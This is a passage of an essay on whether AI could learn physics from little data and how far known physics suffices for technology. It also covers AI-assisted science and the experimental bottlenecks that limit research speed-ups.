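Even Einstein's theoretical judgement could be unreliable. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found almost the right geometric quantity, but they rejected it because they wrongly believed it could not reproduce Newton's gravity, and published much worse equations instead. According to Zahavy, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that those equations failed to explain Mercury's orbit. The orbit therefore helped to expose a wrong theory as well as confirm the right one, which is a bigger role than Yudkowsky gives it.

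### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about program lengths, which people could estimate by writing the shortest programs they can for constant acceleration, Newtonian gravity and general relativity. They could attach the same simulated camera to each and compare the lengths in several programming languages. Nobody can prove in general that a program is the shortest possible, but a large and consistent gap would be informative. If the program for general relativity turned out 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, the odds against general relativity after three frames would be about 10³⁰ to one, so it would hardly deserve to be "under direct consideration".

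A blind test would be more convincing. Researchers could simulate many worlds with different laws, some simple and some not, show a system a few frames from each, and score its predictions for experiments it has not seen. They could also train a language model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it proposes relativity. That would test Zahavy's claim directly, but success would be little evidence about what a system could learn from three frames of an apple, because the texts would contain centuries of experimental results.

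Testing naturalness requires new particle physics experiments. *Physics Briefing Book* proposes precise measurements of the Higgs boson, followed by direct searches for its partners at higher energies. Dimopoulos warns that the colliders with the best chance of testing split supersymmetry may be half a century away.

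## Does ignorance of deeper physics limit what an AI could build?

New colliders may be half a century away, but engineers can usually work without their results, and so could an AI. A heavy particle is hard to detect by watching an apple fall because it hardly affects the apple. For the same reason, anyone predicting how apples, bridges or computer chips behave can ignore the particle.

### Why the known laws may be enough

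Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. These laws make up the Core Theory, the physicist Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model plus general relativity. Carroll relies on it only where gravity is weak, so the Big Bang and the insides of black holes fall outside the claim. The argument goes roughly like this:

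1. At low energies the world follows some quantum field theory, as Weinberg's folk theorem leads us to expect.
2. An effective field theory specifies the energies at which it applies. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, contains no hint of the speed at which it fails.
3. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle.
4. Everyday processes, including chemistry, biology and technology, stay below about 10⁹ eV.
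5. An unknown particle could still matter at those energies if it were light enough and interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter, but then experiments would already have found it.
6. The Core Theory is therefore complete for everyday purposes, whatever lies beneath it.

The fifth step depends on crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that lets one formula describe two processes. The earlier formula for exchanging a particle of mass M, g²/(M² − p²), also applies when an electron and its antiparticle annihilate, with p² now the square of the collision energy. As that energy approaches M, the denominator approaches zero and the collision rate rises to a sharp peak. A particle that pushes noticeably on the electrons in an apple should therefore also appear in a collider with enough energy to make it.

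The Z boson provides a broader check. It can decay into any particle that interacts through the weak force and has less than half the Z's mass, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ eV. Neutrinos from these decays escape undetected, but each extra type of decay shortens the Z's lifetime and broadens its peak, so physicists can count the invisible types too. Carroll gives the result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino. Four kinds would be more than 120 standard deviations from that value. The figure was slightly below three, and in 2020 Patrick Janot and Stanisław Jadach corrected it to 2.9963 ± 0.0074.

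This count misses particles that interact much more weakly. Suppose a particle of 10⁸ eV couples to electric charge a thousandth as strongly as light does, which is roughly the limit that the BaBar experiment in California reached in 2014. The weak coupling reduces its force to a millionth of the electric force. In a hydrogen atom, where the electron's momentum is about 3,700 eV, the particle's mass reduces the force by a further factor of about 10⁹. The result is around 10⁻¹⁵ of the electric force, far too small to matter in chemistry.

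Lighter particles carry forces with a longer range. A particle lighter than 0.002 eV would carry a force with a range of more than 0.1 millimetres, and Carroll reports that any such force between pieces of ordinary matter must be weaker than gravity. (Experimenters at the University of Washington have since extended this limit down to about 0.04 millimetres.) The gravitational attraction between two 70-kilogram people a metre apart is only about the weight of a fine grain of sand. Forces with a shorter range could be stronger than gravity, but the electric force between two protons is 10³⁶ times stronger than the gravity between them. A new force a million times stronger than gravity would still be 10³⁰ times weaker than the electric force.

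### What this implies for technology

Carroll concludes that new discoveries in fundamental physics are unlikely to lead to new technology, and says the last one anyone put to use was the pion, discovered in 1947. Physics laboratories in the United States, Canada and Switzerland later treated cancer patients with pion beams, without much advantage over ordinary radiotherapy. Arguable exceptions include antineutrinos, first detected in 1956, which physicists have used to monitor the power of nuclear reactors. But nearly 80 years with only minor exceptions is good support for the general claim.

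Wilczek (2015) similarly says in *Physics in 100 Years* that experiments have tested the Core Theory more accurately, and in more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering require. An AI that did not know what happens at the Planck scale would therefore be at no disadvantage in designing a drug or a battery.

Carroll acknowledges that quantum field theory might break down even at everyday energies, for instance if measuring a quantum system causes a physical collapse that the theory leaves out. Matter might also follow different laws when it forms something as complicated as a brain. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, takes this possibility seriously and points out that we have almost no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings.

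Page is right about direct evidence, because nobody can calculate from the Core Theory what a brain should do and compare that with what it does. The indirect evidence is better. Brains are made of the same atoms as everything else. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they took in matched the energy they gave out to within about 1 per cent. That test was crude, but a special law for brains would have to agree with it and with everything chemists have learned about the molecules in brain tissue.

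High-energy particles also reach us naturally. A typical cosmic-ray muon at sea level carries about 4 × 10⁹ eV, above Carroll's everyday limit but well inside the tested range. The most energetic cosmic rays carry 10²⁰ eV, but they strike a given square kilometre only about once a century.

The magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, is a more interesting exception. Some theories predict monopoles with masses of 10²⁵ eV or more. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan showed that such a monopole could make nearby protons decay, at a rate that its mass does not suppress. Someone who had one could in principle use it to convert ordinary matter into energy. No foreseeable collider could make such a monopole, and searches for any left over from the early universe have found none. But decoupling guarantees that we can ignore heavy particles only when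 none are present, so it doesn't rule out that someone who found a monopole could use it.

### Knowing the equations is not enough

Laughlin and Pines accept that physicists know the equation for ordinary matter, but argue that it has revealed nothing about many important things. According to them, nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. If describing one particle takes N numbers, describing k particles takes Nᵏ. On a coarse grid of 1,000 points, the ten electrons in one water molecule would take

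1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ numbers

which is far more than all the world's computers could store. Laughlin and Pines say that no computer will ever break this barrier. Approximations can handle larger systems, but they rely on experimental results for guidance, so they are least reliable for unfamiliar materials, where guidance is most necessary.

Their second argument is that large collections of particles follow organising principles of their own, as in the protectorates described earlier, and that someone with only the equation could not work out those principles without experiments. Superconductivity, in which a material loses all electrical resistance, is a good example. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it by accident in 1911. Physicists had the right equation by 1926, but they needed another 31 years to explain superconductivity, even though they could already produce it in the laboratory. Wilczek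 is much more enthusiastic about fundamental laws, but he also says in *Future Summary* that in practice we can deduce numerical consequences directly from them only in special, simple cases.

The argument about memory is weaker than it looks, because Nᵏ is the memory needed to store the complete quantum state, and most questions don't require it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes a similar mistake about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, when it claims that an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Checking every route would take that long, but in 2006 mathematicians used cleverer methods to solve a case with 85,900 cities exactly.

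Physicists have found comparable shortcuts for matter. Density functional theory replaces the full quantum state with the density of electrons at each point, so the water molecule needs 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But nobody knows the exact formula for the energy in terms of the density, and some of the approximations in use are adjusted to fit experiments. A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem by using about ten quantum bits for each electron on this grid, or 100 for the molecule, although preparing them in the right state can be hard.

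These methods have already produced predictions. In 2014 theorists calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, at about two million times atmospheric pressure, would become a superconductor at 191 to 204 kelvin. Experimenters measured 203 kelvin the following year. As well as the equation, the theorists used a theory of superconductivity that grew out of decades of experiments, but that theory let them predict the behaviour of a material nobody had yet measured.

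However, no general method works for every material. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide for every idealised infinite material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. This limit applies to any AI, however intelligent. The materials in the proof are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that real ones are unpredictable.

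### Learning from data instead of equations

Laughlin and Pines called it "patently absurd" to predict how proteins function from the quantum equation. AI has since solved a closely related problem, predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, counts this problem among the bottlenecks that AI has removed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned regularities from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over several decades, without solving the quantum equation. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, an AI model that replaced the whole sequence of calculations in a conventional weather forecast.

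Both examples support Laughlin and Pines's view that experiment is needed, but show that they were too pessimistic about prediction. The examples also suggest that such methods will struggle with materials or molecules unlike anything in the training data.

AI has made direct calculation much easier too. The science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. He chose it because it seemed to require an impractical amount of computing. Von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude succeeded within a month. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes using Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations and applying it in more than a dozen fields, including ecology and population genetics. The results were often correct but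 of little scientific interest until experts in those fields suggested better questions. Neither case tests whether an AI could predict an unknown state of matter from the equation alone.

### An AI with more than three frames

titotal ends the reply to Yudkowsky by arguing that "intelligence is not magic". A reasoner needs observations that suit the question, which usually means isolating one variable at a time with equipment built for the purpose. An AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than humans did from the same information, titotal thinks, but not without the experiments. Titotal also concedes that a real advanced AI would be nowhere near as constrained as the one in the thought experiment.

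This concession matters for AI risk because any current AI system already has the results of Cavendish's experiment, Planck's law and the Standard Model from its training data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that intelligent systems are fast mainly because they reuse knowledge that they or others have already gained, so superintelligence is possible even if learning from nothing is slow. The limits on what an apple video can reveal are therefore weak evidence about the abilities of a system that starts with the scientific literature and can ask people or robots to run new experiments.

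Better reasoning could greatly reduce the number of experiments such a system needs, but it could not remove the need for them. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the hypotheses one by one takes about 500 experiments on average. If every experiment can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough, which is fewer by a factor of about 50. Because a yes or no provides at most one bit of information, no reasoner can average much fewer than ten. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, although some return far more than one bit.

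Sometimes the necessary experiments are already in the literature. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. After two days, the company's Co-Scientist system listed the same explanation first among five. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the pieces had already been published separately and the system had put them together. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in the supplement to their book. But Penadés knew the first answer was right only because the laboratory had already done the work.

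In another case, the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. With only five drugs, this is weak evidence that the AI chooses better. If two of the five work, random picking would put both among the AI's three 30 per cent of the time.

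### Has testing become the bottleneck?

If AI makes hypotheses easy to produce, scientists may soon have more of them than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues found that about 25 per cent had a smaller backlog.

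These figures suggest a real shift, though a smaller one than the headlines imply. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that physical experiments or data collection limited nearly a quarter of the scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. So laboratory work does not seem to have been the main constraint for most of the sample. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Little is lost when poor hypotheses go untested, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested ones.

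Checking the AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the time saved verifying its output. A computer can often check a result in mathematics, but checking one in biology may require an experiment, such as growing cells for weeks.

The share of a project that consists of physical work limits how much AI can speed it up. If physical work takes a share s of the time, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

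1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of time spent on physical work | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 6% | 6.5 | 17 |

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses a more detailed economic model and finds a similar pattern. With current AI, research output in statistics and computer science could roughly double, and automating every non-physical step could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. Laboratory work keeps the gains in biology and chemistry lower. Anthropic, which sells the AI in question, presents these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts.

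The formula assumes that a project needs the same number of experiments as before. If an AI chose its experiments well enough to need half as many, the 50 per cent project in the table could become four times faster instead of two. Fields where experiments are slow or expensive have the most to gain.

Automation could also speed up the experiments themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes laboratories where AI systems can order physical experiments as services through software. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories are expensive and so far mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Robots also cannot make cells divide faster. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, says the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is still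 widening in most fields.
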